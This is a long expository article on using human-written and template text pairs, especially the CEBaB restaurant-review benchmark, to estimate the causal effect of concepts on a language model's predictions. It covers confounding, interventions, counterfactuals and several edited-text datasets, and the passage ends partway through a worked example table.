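# Human-written text pairs as evidence about what causes a language model's output

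## Why the text needed for a causal test is usually missing

Sentiment analysis means judging from a text how favourable its author's opinion was. A sentiment model for restaurant reviews gives each review a score, such as one to five stars. Most such models are neural networks, and inspecting the numbers inside them reveals little about why one review got four stars and another got two.

People who rely on such a model usually ask about concepts, which are properties a text expresses that people can name and label, such as the quality of the food. They may want to know whether the score goes up because the reviewer praised the food or because of something that tends to come with good food, such as attentive waiters. The obvious test is to compare the model's score for the review with its score for the same review as it would have read had the food been different. Almost nobody has that other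 review, so researchers ask someone to write it by turning the praise of the food into a complaint and leaving the rest alone. They then run the model on both versions. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit restaurant reviews this way.

How well an edited text can replace the missing one depends on what is missing and why ordinary reviews, despite their huge numbers, cannot supply it.

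### When good food and good service go together

In a hypothetical example, 100 reviews each have a label for food and a label for service. The model gives two stars when both are bad, adds one star for good food, and adds two stars for good service.

| Food | Service | Number of reviews | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40 | 5 |
| good | bad | 10 | 3 |
| bad | good | 10 | 4 |
| bad | bad | 40 | 2 |

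The scoring rule makes good food worth exactly one star. An analyst who does not know the rule might compare averages. The 50 reviews with good food average 4.6 stars and the 50 with bad food average 2.4, a difference of 2.2 stars, which is more than twice the true effect. Good service is worth two stars and appears in 80% of the good-food reviews but only 20% of the bad-food reviews, so it adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 stars to the difference. The same comparison would give a "food effect" of 1.2 stars even if the model's score did not depend on food at all.

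Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the plain difference in averages the "prima facie" causal effect. He shows that when the true effect is the same for every case, this difference equals the true effect plus the amount by which the two groups would have differed anyway. If all the food in the table had been bad, the reviews now in the good-food group would average 3.6 and the others 2.4, a difference of 1.2. Adding the true effect of 1.0 gives the plain difference of 2.2.

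This is confounding, which occurs when something besides the concept under study influences the outcome and varies with the concept. A competent restaurant owner, for example, might hire both a good cook and good waiters, so the quality of food and service would vary together. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from political commentary. A liberal columnist will choose different adjectives when writing about a conservative politician than when writing about an ally, so comparing articles with and without positive adjectives partly means comparing articles about different politicians.

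Methods more sophisticated than crude averages can make the same error. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, colouring 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Changing only the colour of a test bar did not change the network's prediction, so colour had no effect on it. Yet TCAV, an explanation method that measures how sensitive the output is to a direction inside the network associated with a concept, gave colour the maximum score of 1.0. When the colours were balanced across the two classes, TCAV gave the correct score of zero. Goyal and colleagues could catch the error because they drew the bars themselves and could redraw any of them in the other colour, but nobody has that kind of control over what diners write.

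A standard remedy for a measured confounder is to make the comparison separately at each level of the confounder, then average the results, weighted by how common each level is (Pearl, 2019, *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*). Good food raises the score from 4 to 5 among reviews with good service, and from 2 to 3 among those with bad service. Half the reviews fall in each group, so the adjusted effect is one star, which is correct.

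The result is correct because the table lists everything that matters. For real reviews, an analyst would need labels for everything that is correlated with good food and also affects the text or the score, such as prices, the wait for a table, the reviewer's mood, and perhaps how much people who book good restaurants like to write. Goyal and colleagues gave up on such a list for photographs because they thought it hopeless in most cases to account for every confounder, and prose seems no easier. The analyst also can't tell from the data that the list is too short. In Pearl's three-variable example, no pattern in the data could confirm or refute the assumption that the one measured confounder is the only one.

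### Setting a concept from outside

Causal inference has a notation for the gap between the naive figure and the adjusted one. Write f for the model, X for the text and E for an average. Then

E[f(X) | food = good] = 4.6

is the average score of the reviews in which the food happened to be good, while

E[f(X) | do(food = good)] = 4.0

is the average score there would be if someone had seen to it that the food was good everywhere, under competent and incompetent owners alike. The *do* marks an intervention, which means setting a concept to a chosen value from outside, whatever would normally have determined it. Feder and colleagues remark that the two quantities rarely coincide.

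What an intervention changes is the data-generating process, the chain of causes that runs from the world through a writer to a text. Goyal and colleagues write it for images, and Feder and colleagues for texts, as two steps. Background factors first settle the concepts (good food, rude waiter). The concepts, together with further background factors, then settle the text. An intervention overwrites one concept between those steps and lets the remainder run as usual. Both papers assume that one concept can change while the others stay put, and Goyal and colleagues concede that this may fail, for example when two concepts exclude each other. (If bad food would itself have made the waiters defensive, the effect with that consequence differs from the effect without it.)

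The average concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues named CaCE, is then a difference between two interventions, where c and c′ are two values of a concept C:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

For food in the table, the effect is 4.0 − 3.0, or one star. The definition needs both values because, as Holland stresses, a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. Changing a review from criticizing the food to praising it is different from adding praise to a review that never mentioned the food.

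### One diner on one evening

All of this concerns averages over many reviews, but often the question is about a single review. Suppose a diner had excellent lobster and a rude waiter, and the model gave the diner's review four stars. We want to know how many stars the model would have given the diner's review if the lobster had been terrible.

That is a counterfactual question, and it asks for more than an intervention does. It refers to something that has already happened and holds everything about that occasion fixed except the one concept. The usual symbol for what stays fixed is u, the situation: everything that led to the text apart from the concepts under study, such as who the diner was, what they had expected, and how they tend to put things. Abraham and colleagues define the individual concept effect, or ICaCE, accordingly, with x_u for the review that the situation actually produced:

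ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x_u)

An average remains in the formula because even a fixed situation could lead to more than one wording.

Pearl arranges causal questions in three levels, from lowest to highest: association (what goes with what), intervention and counterfactuals. Answers at a higher level yield answers at lower levels, but not the reverse. In his example, a drug trial gives the drug's average effect, but no one can rerun the trial to find out how the patients who took the drug would have fared without it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) includes a theorem with a similar conclusion, that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined.

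Suppose a restaurant owner decides by coin toss which tables get the good lobster, and the reviews from those tables score one star higher on average. The average would be the same whether every diner's review gained a star, or half gained two stars and the other half, from diners who cared only about the view, gained nothing. Someone who wants to know about one particular review cannot tell which case it belongs to. Holland writes that when the interest is in a single case, the average effect "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

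### The model can run again, the evening cannot

Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a fourth-grader who spends the year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the old one.

Holland allows for cases where the problem loses its grip, and one of them is a light switch. A person who flicks it off and on believes they have seen what the room is like both ways. That belief rests on assumptions: the light behaves the same from one minute to the next, and having been off a moment ago does not alter how it behaves when on. For people those assumptions are mostly hopeless. For a trained model with fixed parameters they hold about as well as they ever do. It gives the same scores to the same review today and tomorrow, and scoring one review leaves no trace on how it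 scores the next. (A chatbot that picks its words partly at random will vary, but anyone can start it afresh as often as they like and average the results.)

A researcher can get the model's score for any text in a fraction of a second, so the model's output is never what is missing. Goyal and colleagues make this point in their causal diagram. They draw a thick arrow from the image to the classifier's output, because that mechanism can be inspected, and thin arrows from the concepts to the image, because that process occurs in nature and may be very complicated. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a textual counterfactual, which is the text that the altered concept would have led to, and a prediction counterfactual, which is the score the model gives that text. A researcher who has the textual counterfactual can get the prediction counterfactual by running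 the model once.

A causal test needs the counterfactual text, which is the text the same situation would have produced if one concept had been different. If a diner reviews an excellent lobster, the review they would have written about a terrible one does not exist. Collecting more reviews does not help, because every other review comes from a different situation. A researcher could compute the counterfactual text from a complete description of the data-generating process, but *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) points out that no one has such a description for a real problem. The paper therefore calls every substitute an approximation, whether a person or a program produced it.

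The counterfactual text does not depend on the model being tested, so once someone has written a good substitute for it, researchers can use that substitute to test any model that takes reviews as input, including models built later.

Abraham and colleagues describe CEBaB as a benchmark with "interventional data", although each of its pairs aims at a counterfactual, the same situation with different food. The word fits in one respect, because the editing instruction sets the food label without regard to how good the service was. This removes the correlation between food and service that distorted the averages in the table. If the edited texts really were counterfactual texts, averaging over them would also answer the interventional question, provided the original reviews were representative. But crowdworkers edited finished reviews, and nobody changed the food itself. Toker and colleagues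 also call CEBaB an interventional dataset, but in the same passage they object that its counterfactuals do not arise from actual interventions in the data-generating process, so the effects computed from them only approximate effects that no one has observed. The objection seems right as a description, though how much it matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the pairs.

### Three things to learn from the same pair

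Suppose a crowdworker edits a review to say the food was bad instead of good, and also adds two exclamation marks. The model's score then drops by two stars.

If a developer only wants to know how a change of wording affects the model's output, the pair is sound evidence. The model rated one text two stars lower than the other, and that is true whatever the diner would have written. The developer will still want to find out whether the lobster or the exclamation marks caused the difference, but can do so with more edits and runs.

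A restaurant chain that ranks its branches by the model's scores has a different concern, which is how a branch's score would change if it hired a better cook. The cook would affect the score through the reviews that diners write, so a text pair helps only to the extent that the edited review resembles what the diner would have written had the food been different. If a crowdworker adds exclamation marks when editing a review to complain about the food, their effect on the score should count only if real diners also add them when the food is bad. Otherwise it is an error, and running the model cannot show whether real diners would add them. ICaCE, as Abraham and colleagues define it, concerns this kind of change, since it refers to the circumstances behind the review.

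The pairs can also show how human readers react to the edits, which matters to anyone who wants a model to respond to reviews roughly as people do. Abraham and colleagues had five crowdworkers give a star rating to each text, original or edited. Changing a review's view of the food from negative to positive raised the readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and the same change for service raised them by 0.98. For BERT, a small language model by present standards, which they had trained to predict the stars, the increases were 1.90 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of figures well aligned. The food figures nearly match, but the service effect was almost half a star larger for BERT than for the readers, a large difference when the readers' effect was only about one star. That gap does not make 1.42 a bad measurement of BERT, because a model may respond to service more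 strongly than people do, and an accurate account of the model should include that.

Abraham and colleagues call the readers' figures an estimate of real-world effects, but that description needs some care because the raters judged only the texts and had not been at the dinner. A diner whose lobster really had been terrible might have given the evening one star, while five raters gave the edited review three.

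## Kinds of paired texts: found, edited by people, and built from templates

To get a pair of texts, a researcher can look for two similar ones that people have already written. A researcher can also pay a crowdworker to edit a text, for example by turning praise of a lobster into a complaint, or have a program fill the blanks in a sentence in two different ways. These methods differ in who makes the change and in what stays the same.

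| Kind | Who makes the change | What stays the same | What else may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found pair | Someone writing for their own purposes | Whatever the researcher matched on, such as the author | Everything else, including the reason for writing | A shop announces one sale in two differently worded posts |
| Pair edited by people | Someone following a researcher's instructions | The parts of the original that the editor leaves alone | Anything the editor alters along the way | "The soup was superb" becomes "the soup was cold" |
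| Template pair | A program | Every word outside the blanks | Whatever else the inserted words suggest | "Anna feels glad" becomes "Tom feels glad" |

In most human-written pairs, only the starting text occurred naturally, and researchers asked crowdworkers to write the second. People sometimes call all human-written pairs "naturally occurring", but the term is strictly accurate only for found pairs, in which both texts occurred naturally. Found pairs also give the researcher the least control.

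### Pairs that nobody asked for

Twitter users often post the same link twice in different words. *The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) used these pairs to study whether wording affects how often people pass a message on. For example, the ABC account posted a link with the words "Workers, families take stand against Thanksgiving hours" and got 46 retweets. Its other tweet with the same link named two of the employers and got 27. Both tweets came from the same account and covered the same topic, so neither the account's fame nor the topic can explain the gap.

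Timing might explain the difference in retweets, since followers may prefer whichever tweet they see first. To check this, Tan and colleagues used 632,000 pairs in which the two tweets were identical except for spacing. If only wording mattered, identical tweets would get equal numbers of retweets on average. The numbers were nearly equal when the second tweet came within 12 hours and the author had more than 5,000 followers, so the researchers kept only pairs that met both conditions. They then dropped the half with the most similar wording and kept only the 5% at each extreme of the difference in retweets. This reduced 1.77 million pairs to 11,404, and a second round of collection added 1,770 for a final test.

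A classifier trained on unpaired tweets, along with follower counts and posting times, could tell the most retweeted tweets from the least retweeted with 98.8% accuracy. When it had to pick the more successful tweet in each pair, its accuracy was only 55.9%, where guessing would get 50%. A classifier trained on the pairs reached 66.5%, and people averaged 61.3% on a separate sample. The first classifier had apparently learned mostly about authors and topics, the same kind of confounding that inflated the effect of good food in the restaurant table.

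Still, these pairs do not isolate a concept. The two ABC tweets differ in length, in tone and in whether they name a company, and we cannot tell from the retweet counts which of these differences mattered. We also cannot use the pairs to estimate the average effect of wording, because the study selected them for their large differences in retweets. Nobody recorded why people posted twice, either. Tan and colleagues suspect that some were disappointed by the response to their first tweet. If so, the situation changed between the two texts, because these people knew how the first tweet had done when they wrote the second.

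Wikipedia offers pairs that are much closer in wording. Its policy requires a neutral point of view, and editors who enforce the policy often mention it in the comment attached to their change. Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, collected 423,823 revisions with such comments. They discarded some, such as those that changed more than one sentence, corrected spelling or added references, and kept 181,496 pairs of sentences. In one pair, an editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on" in a sentence claiming that a game took its gameplay from another game. Editors changed an average of about four words per sentence, and in 55,503 pairs they changed or deleted a single word. These count as found pairs, even though they result from edits, because the editors were improving an encyclopedia, not following a researcher's instructions.

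The label "biased" covers several things in these pairs. Pryzant and colleagues sorted 500 of them by hand and found that 57.7% involved slanted wording, 25.0% made a claim sound more or less certain than it should, 11.7% contained assumptions about a social group, and 5.6% were noise. The other pairs have no such labels. According to *Mind Your POV* (2018), each Wikipedia revision comes with the text, an identifier, the time, the contributor, a comment and a checksum. None of these shows whether the editor made the change because of a quarrel with another editor, or whether the editor thought the original sentence was slanted or false. An editor who changes "revealing a vast world conspiracy" to "alleging a vast world conspiracy" may have thought the original was both slanted and false.

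Researchers use found pairs to test models. Pryzant and colleagues used theirs to train and test systems that rewrite biased sentences. *It's All Relative* (2023) paired whole articles from before and after such edits to train and evaluate a model that scores documents for bias. *WETBench* (2025) added Portuguese and Vietnamese sentence pairs, as well as English paragraphs, for a benchmark on detecting machine-generated text. These projects test how well a system performs a task, not how much a named concept changes a model's output. Someone could use the Wikipedia pairs to measure that by running a sentiment model on both versions of the "pilfered" sentence, but it would be hard to say which concept the rewording had changed.

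### Edits that have to change the right answer

Researchers who ask people to write the second text of a pair can specify what should change. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to reverse the overall verdict of IMDb film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 out of 10 to 8. Others added sarcastic quotation marks or inserted an adjective such as "predictable".

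Two workers revised each of 2,500 reviews, at 65 cents a revision. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the revisions, mostly because the verdict had not changed or the text was spam. They then chose one acceptable revision at random for each review, which left 2,440 pairs.

They did the same for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Given the premise that students are inside a lecture hall, "Students are indoors" follows. A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", which contradicts the premise. Some workers edited only the hypothesis and others only the premise, and together they produced 9,064 revised examples. Crowdworkers had written the original hypotheses for an earlier dataset, so even some of the starting text was created for research.

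*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes contrast sets edited by researchers who knew each dataset well and in most cases had built it. A contrast set is a small group of variations on one test example, most of which have a different correct answer from the original. The researchers did not consult a model while editing, to avoid tailoring the examples to one model's weaknesses. In a sentence saying that an astronaut's career followed a normal progression "once she was picked", one edit reversed the order of events by changing the phrase to "before she was picked". The researchers made between 150 and 994 examples for each of ten datasets, and most took one to three minutes.

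Both projects found that models did worse on the edited texts:

| Project | Task | Model | Score on originals | Score on edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and colleagues | Film reviews | Linear classifier (SVM) | 80.0 | 51.0 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Film reviews | BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| Kaushik and colleagues | Inference, premise edited | BERT | 72.2 | 39.7 |
| Gardner and colleagues | Film reviews | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 |
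| Gardner and colleagues | Order of events | CogCompTime2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 |
| Gardner and colleagues | Reading with arithmetic | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row, where the score also includes partial credit. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores illustrate what such tests can detect but don't indicate how well current systems would do.

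The models seem to have relied on clues that the editors left in place. Kaushik and colleagues found some support for this in their linear classifiers, which treated words such as "romantic" as signs of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Editors had no reason to change a film's genre, so those words could not help tell a review from its revision. But editing also leaves traces, and BERT could learn to tell revised reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT only on revised reviews, it scored 90.8% on those and 80.4% on originals. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from testing a model on a kind of text it was not trained on.

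Gardner and colleagues checked whether their edited examples were harder than the originals by taking the tests themselves, with nobody judging examples they had written. Their accuracy on film reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.9%, so difficulty cannot explain BERT's loss of almost ten points. The evidence is weaker for Quoref, a reading task about who or what a passage refers to, where the researchers' score fell by 6.8 points, nearly half of the model's 15.1-point loss. They also caution that contrast sets can reveal a model's failures but cannot confirm that it has none, because no one can write every possible variation.

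### Why reversing a verdict is not the same as changing the food

Suppose a restaurant review praises both the food and the service. The model from the first section's example, which adds one star for good food and two for good service, gives it five stars. Three crowdworkers each edit the review, with instructions to make it unfavourable. The first changes it to say that the food was inedible, the second to say that the waiter was extremely rude, and the third to say both. If the complaints are strong enough, human readers will call all three versions unfavourable, so all three workers have followed the instructions. But the model's score falls by one star for the first version, two for the second and three for the third.

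The size of the effect depends on a choice that the first instruction left to the worker. An instruction to make the food bad and leave everything else alone removes that choice, and the effect in this example is then always one star. In the notation of the first section, this second instruction corresponds to do(food = bad), whereas the first can be met by any combination of changes that produces a given verdict.

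In practice, workers do edit the same text in different places. Kaushik and colleagues compared the places where two workers had edited the same film review, and divided the number both had changed by the number at least one had changed. The overlap was 25.5%. The measure ignores which words the workers used, so the low figure is not just due to different choices of synonym.

How much a worker has to change also varies with the review. A lukewarm review may need one new sentence to become unfavourable, while an enthusiastic one may need a dozen changes. Averaging the model's responses mixes these small interventions with large ones. A concept edit avoids this problem because the overall verdict need not change. If a worker adds a complaint about noise to a review of a wonderful meal, readers may still consider the review favourable, and the pair is as useful as any other for measuring how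 noise affects the score.

Another difference is that when an edit flips a review's label, the new label is the correct answer. A model that still calls the revised review favourable is wrong, so researchers can report accuracy. They can also measure how many stars a model deducts for bad service, but they have no correct number to compare it with. Accuracy also ignores how much the model's output changes. If a classifier's estimated probability that a review is favourable falls from 99% to 51%, its answer counts as unchanged, while a fall from 51% to 49% counts as a change.

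It seems fair to treat a film reviewer's overall opinion as a concept in itself. Reversing the verdict can then show whether a model responds to overall opinion, but not whether the acting or the plot was responsible. This approach does not work for natural language inference, where the label describes how two sentences relate rather than a property that either sentence expresses.

The term "edit pair" is best kept for two texts that come from the same original and differ in the label of only one concept. CEBaB aimed to produce such pairs of restaurant reviews. Many reversed film reviews would not qualify, because the worker changed several concepts at once. Contrast sets can come closer to this standard when the editors note the kind of change in each example. For the task about the order of events, such notes showed that the model was right on 66.5% of the examples that changed which event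 the text mentioned first, and on 60.0% of those that changed a word such as "once" or "before".

### Filling in the blanks

Pairs built from templates don't depend on an editor's judgment. Feder and colleagues wanted to check CausaLM against known effects, but they considered it intractable in most cases to generate a natural text that differs from another in only one concept. One of the datasets they used, EEEC, consists of template sentences about a person's mood. A program fills the blanks with names and other words that indicate the person's gender or race, so it can produce the same sentence about a man and about a woman.

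Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, built a larger version of EEEC called EEEC+. They used 242 sentence frames about a person and 102 filler sentences about unrelated matters, all drafted by GPT-3.5 and checked by hand. Each frame has blanks for a first name, an adjective that sets the mood and, where needed, a pronoun. The names come from voter records, with ten for each combination of two genders and three racial groups. To change the gender, the program replaces the words in the blanks that indicate it.

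One of the 40,000 texts begins "Heidi found her in an amazing situation, offering solace during a personal crisis" and continues with factory workers trying to meet their deadlines. Changing the gender might turn Heidi into Jake and "her" into "him", leaving every other word unchanged. The adjective alone determines the correct mood, so a mood classifier should give both versions the same answer. Lemberger and Saillenfest could also create a bias of known strength. In one version of the training data, they made women the subject of 80% of the joyful texts and 20% of the others.

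Hardly anyone writes texts like the ones these templates produce. In the example, Heidi's situation is amazing although somebody is having a personal crisis, and the factory workers are unrelated to both. A name may affect a model's output differently in such a text than in a letter or a news story, and generating more texts from the same 242 frames would not reveal the difference.

Controlling the exact words also does not fully control the concept. The names for Black women in EEEC+ include Queen and Princess, and those for white women include Misty and Penny. Replacing Claire with Queen changes the perceived race but also adds a word with other associations, which may have affected the results. When Lemberger and Saillenfest trained a classifier on data in which gender and mood were unrelated, changing the gender still shifted its predicted mood probabilities by 0.159 on average, on a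 scale from 0 to 1. The average shift was 0.225 for a classifier trained on the skewed data. Their measure counts the size of each shift but ignores its direction, so random differences between names add up instead of canceling out. Replacing one woman's name with another's would show how much of the 0.159 is unrelated to gender.

A program can also make exact changes to texts that people wrote. For example, Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, used a program to misspell words or shuffle sentences in real student essays to see how automatic graders would respond. This avoids artificial starting texts, but it only works for concepts that a simple rule can find and change, such as spelling. It doesn't work for the quality of a meal, because diners can complain about that in too many different ways. Even a simple swap can produce an odd text. Lemberger and Saillenfest describe biographies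 in which researchers swapped the words that indicate gender, and they call the results flawed because other details that tend to go with gender stayed the same.

### Cases that test the definitions

If one diner praises a restaurant's food in a review and another complains about it, their reviews are a found pair, because both diners wrote for their own reasons. The restaurant is the same, but the rest of the situation may differ. Even if they shared a dish, they probably disagree about it because the diners themselves differ, and they may also write differently about everything else. Researchers don't have the review that the first diner would have written in a different situation, so they sometimes substitute another diner's review that has the concept labels they want. The substitute is called a matched text.

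When someone rewrites their own post, the kind of pair depends on why they did it. If a blogger softens an angry post the next morning, the two versions are a found pair, and whatever happened overnight is part of the difference between them. If a researcher had asked the blogger to make the post less angry and change nothing else, the same two texts would be a pair edited by people. An author who edits on request knows much more than a crowdworker about the situation behind the original, but that doesn't guarantee a good counterfactual text, since people may be poor judges of what they would have written.

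A translation keeps the author, the occasion and, ideally, the content, but changes nearly every word. If the question is whether the model scores Spanish reviews lower than English ones, language is the concept and a commissioned translation is an edited text. The translation may still differ from the counterfactual text, which is the review the same diner would have written in Spanish. A review and its translation are not an edit pair for studying how the food affects the model's score, because both give the same account of the food.

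## How CEBaB was built and what effects it measures

CEBaB (Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark) is a shared test for explanation methods, which are procedures that predict how much a concept affects a model's output. Abraham and colleagues chose the concept for every edit themselves, whereas an instruction to reverse a review's verdict leaves that choice to the editor. They paid other people to check the results.

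### From 2,299 reviews to 15,089 texts

CEBaB starts from reviews that diners wrote in 2010 on OpenTable, a restaurant booking site. Christopher Potts, one of the dataset's eight creators, downloaded a large collection of them that year. Abraham and colleagues later drew 2,299 reviews at random from this collection, with a focus on restaurants in the United States.

The reviews cover 1,084 restaurants, and almost half are about Italian food. Most of the diners (1,451, or 63%) gave one or two stars out of five, so the reviews are probably more negative than restaurant reviews in general. The creators did not try to cover cuisines or regions evenly, and they endorse the dataset only for research on sentiment analysis and for assessing explanation methods. An average over CEBaB therefore describes these particular reviews, and a collection with more positive reviews might give a different average.

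Workers edited the reviews on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All the crowdwork ran from 31 January to 24 February 2022. Each editing task was to make a review positive about an assigned concept (food, service, ambiance or noise), make it negative about that concept, or hide the diner's opinion of it, while keeping everything else in the text the same. The dataset labels a hidden opinion "unknown", but "not mentioned" is easier to follow.

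Abraham and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a toy review, much shorter than the real ones. These are five of its nine versions, with the star ratings from their illustration:

| Goal of the edit | Text | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| none (original) | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | 4 |
| food: negative | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 2 |
| food: not mentioned | Excellent decor, but rude waiter. | 3 |
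| service: positive | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | 5 |
| noise: negative | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | 3 |

Each of the four concepts can change to either of two other values, so a review has eight possible edits. Workers wrote 12,790 edits, about 5.6 per review, which brought the total to 15,089 texts.

Setting the food concept to "not mentioned" is an intervention on what the diner chose to write about. For example, the dataset's documentation includes a review of a restaurant called Molino's, in which the diner complains that the place overbooked and did not honour a reservation. The review doesn't mention the food, but the OpenTable record that Abraham and colleagues kept alongside the text shows that the same diner rated it three out of five. A change in the kitchen can make the food better or worse, but it cannot directly make a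 diner leave the food out of a review. For a restaurant chain deciding whether to hire a better cook, the relevant edits are therefore the ones between negative and positive, and even those leave out the possibility that a better cook would make more diners mention the food.

All 254 participants came from a pool that the researchers had vetted in earlier projects. Among them, 183 people wrote edits, 174 labelled concepts and 155 gave star ratings, and many did more than one of these jobs. They earned 25 cents per edit and 35 cents for labelling or rating a batch of ten texts. At those rates, the 12,790 edits cost about $3,200 and the star ratings about $2,600, before any fees. That is cheap for a dataset of this kind (Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for each revision of a film review).

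### How workers checked one another

To check whether an edit had succeeded, Abraham and colleagues asked five workers to label the text positive, negative or "can't tell" on a given concept, such as food. They accepted a label if at least three workers chose it. For 99% of the edits, the accepted label matched the one the editor was aiming for.

That figure does not show that everything else in the review stayed the same. Checking that requires the labels for the other three concepts, and some of those are missing. Of the 15,089 texts, 14,065 have a label for food, 12,198 for service, 10,849 for ambiance and only 9,541 for noise. More than a third of the texts have no noise label, and the Molino's record has blanks for both food and ambiance. If a worker editing the food also made the restaurant sound louder, the change could not be detected from the labels when the one for noise is blank.

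In 642 cases, a worker labelled their own text, which the researchers had tried to prevent. Leaving those labels out would have affected the majority in only 24 cases, so the researchers kept them.

Five workers gave each text a star rating. For 88% of the texts, at least three of them gave the same rating. The dataset records "no majority" for the remaining 1,879.

Most edits changed much of the text. The researchers counted the character changes needed to turn the original into the edit, then divided by the length of the longer text. The results cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, and the higher value means that the changes amounted to about three quarters of the longer text. Such large changes are less of a concern because many of the reviews are short and the easiest way to hide an opinion is to delete it. One worker kept only the words "I liked the restaurant a lot" when asked to hide the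 opinion of the food.

### Which texts form a pair

By Abraham and colleagues' count, CEBaB contains 9,768 edit pairs, in which only one concept's label differs:

| Concept | Negative and positive | Negative and not mentioned | Positive and not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 898 | 1,316 | 1,291 | 3,505 |
| Service | 851 | 857 | 938 | 2,646 |
| Ambiance | 947 | 585 | 472 | 2,004 |
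| Noise | 1,145 | 208 | 260 | 1,613 |

The number of pairs depends on how they are counted. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, count 19,684 pairs in the training portion alone, so they must have used a looser definition of a pair or counted some pairs in both directions.

Both texts in a pair can be edits. For example, one worker may edit a review to praise the service while another edits the same review to criticize it. Abraham and colleagues print eight pairs chosen at random, and four of them consist of two edits. One of these pairs has two versions of a review of a Sunday jazz brunch, one with great service and one with horrid service. The individual effect is meant to start from a text that a real situation produced, but a pair of edits contains no such text. A mistake by either worker can also distort the effect.

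The noise row is unusual in that 71% of its pairs contrast praise with complaint. This may be because diners seldom mention noise, so workers often had to write both the quiet version and the loud one from scratch. Of the texts with a noise label, 62% do not mention noise.

### Keeping related texts together

Abraham and colleagues kept each original review and all its edits together when they divided the texts into training and test portions. If they had put the review with the excellent lobster in the training portion and the version with the terrible lobster in the test portion, a model could have recognized the decor and the waiter from training, and the test would partly have measured memorization.

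CEBaB's full training set has 11,728 texts. A model that sees the same review with good food at four stars and bad food at two can learn the effect of food by comparing them, which no ordinary collection of reviews would allow. To prevent this, the main experiments train all their models on a smaller set of 1,755 texts, one from each family of related texts. The other 544 families, with about 3,360 texts, are in the development and test sets.

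Another rule put a whole family of texts into the training portion if any text in it lacked a majority for its star rating. Every text in the test portion therefore has a majority rating to compare a prediction with. But the rule also keeps reviews that readers disagreed about out of the test portion, and some of those are probably mixed reviews in which a waiter's manners could change the rating. For this reason alone, average effects in the test portion may differ from those in the whole dataset.

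The same worker could contribute edits to several portions of the dataset, so a model might learn the habits of individual workers. To test this, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to guess which of the five most productive workers had written a text. It was right 27% of the time, compared with 16% for random guesses. They consider the problem limited, which seems fair, although the texts clearly contain some clues to who wrote them.

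### The individual effect, as defined and as computed

The individual concept effect, or ICaCE, is the effect that Abraham and colleagues would like to know (x_u is again the review that the situation u produced):

ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x_u)

To compute the first term exactly, we would have to take the diner's actual evening, set the food to the new value c′, collect every review the diner might then have written, run the model on each, and average the outputs.

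The definition also requires u to include the writer's habits and mood as well as the dinner. Wu and colleagues split the background into the dining experience, U, and the writing experience, V. In their diagram, the dining experience affects the text only through the four concepts. If that were literally true and the definition held only U fixed, the average would run over everything that any diner might write about a dinner with those four labels. An unrelated diner's review with matching labels would then be as good a substitute as a careful edit. Wu and colleagues avoid this by holding both U and V fixed in the counterfactual text, and Abraham and colleagues let u affect the text directly as well as through the concepts.

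The formula that Abraham and colleagues actually compute needs only two texts and two runs of the model:

estimated ICaCE = f(text with C = c′) − f(text with C = c)

Here both texts come from the same original, and c and c′ are the two values of the concept. This replaces the average over possible reviews with a single text, and it replaces the diner's own words with a crowdworker's. Both replacements can go wrong. (Whether a single text is enough is partly testable, because workers sometimes edited the same review twice with the same goal.)

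The same subtraction works for human readers. If h is the star rating that readers gave a text, the human-rating effect is:

human effect = h(text with C = c′) − h(text with C = c)

Abraham and colleagues call this an individual treatment effect, the usual term in medicine and economics.

### The lobster example in numbers

A sentiment model of the kind tested in the CEBaB paper gives a probability for each of the five star ratings. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how to calculate the effect of changing the food from positive to negative in the toy review.

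| Rating | Excellent lobster | Terrible lobster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0.02 | 0.25 | +0.23 |
| 2 stars | 0.08 | 0.45 | +0.37 |
| 3 stars | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| 4 stars | 0.45 | 0.06 | −0.39 |
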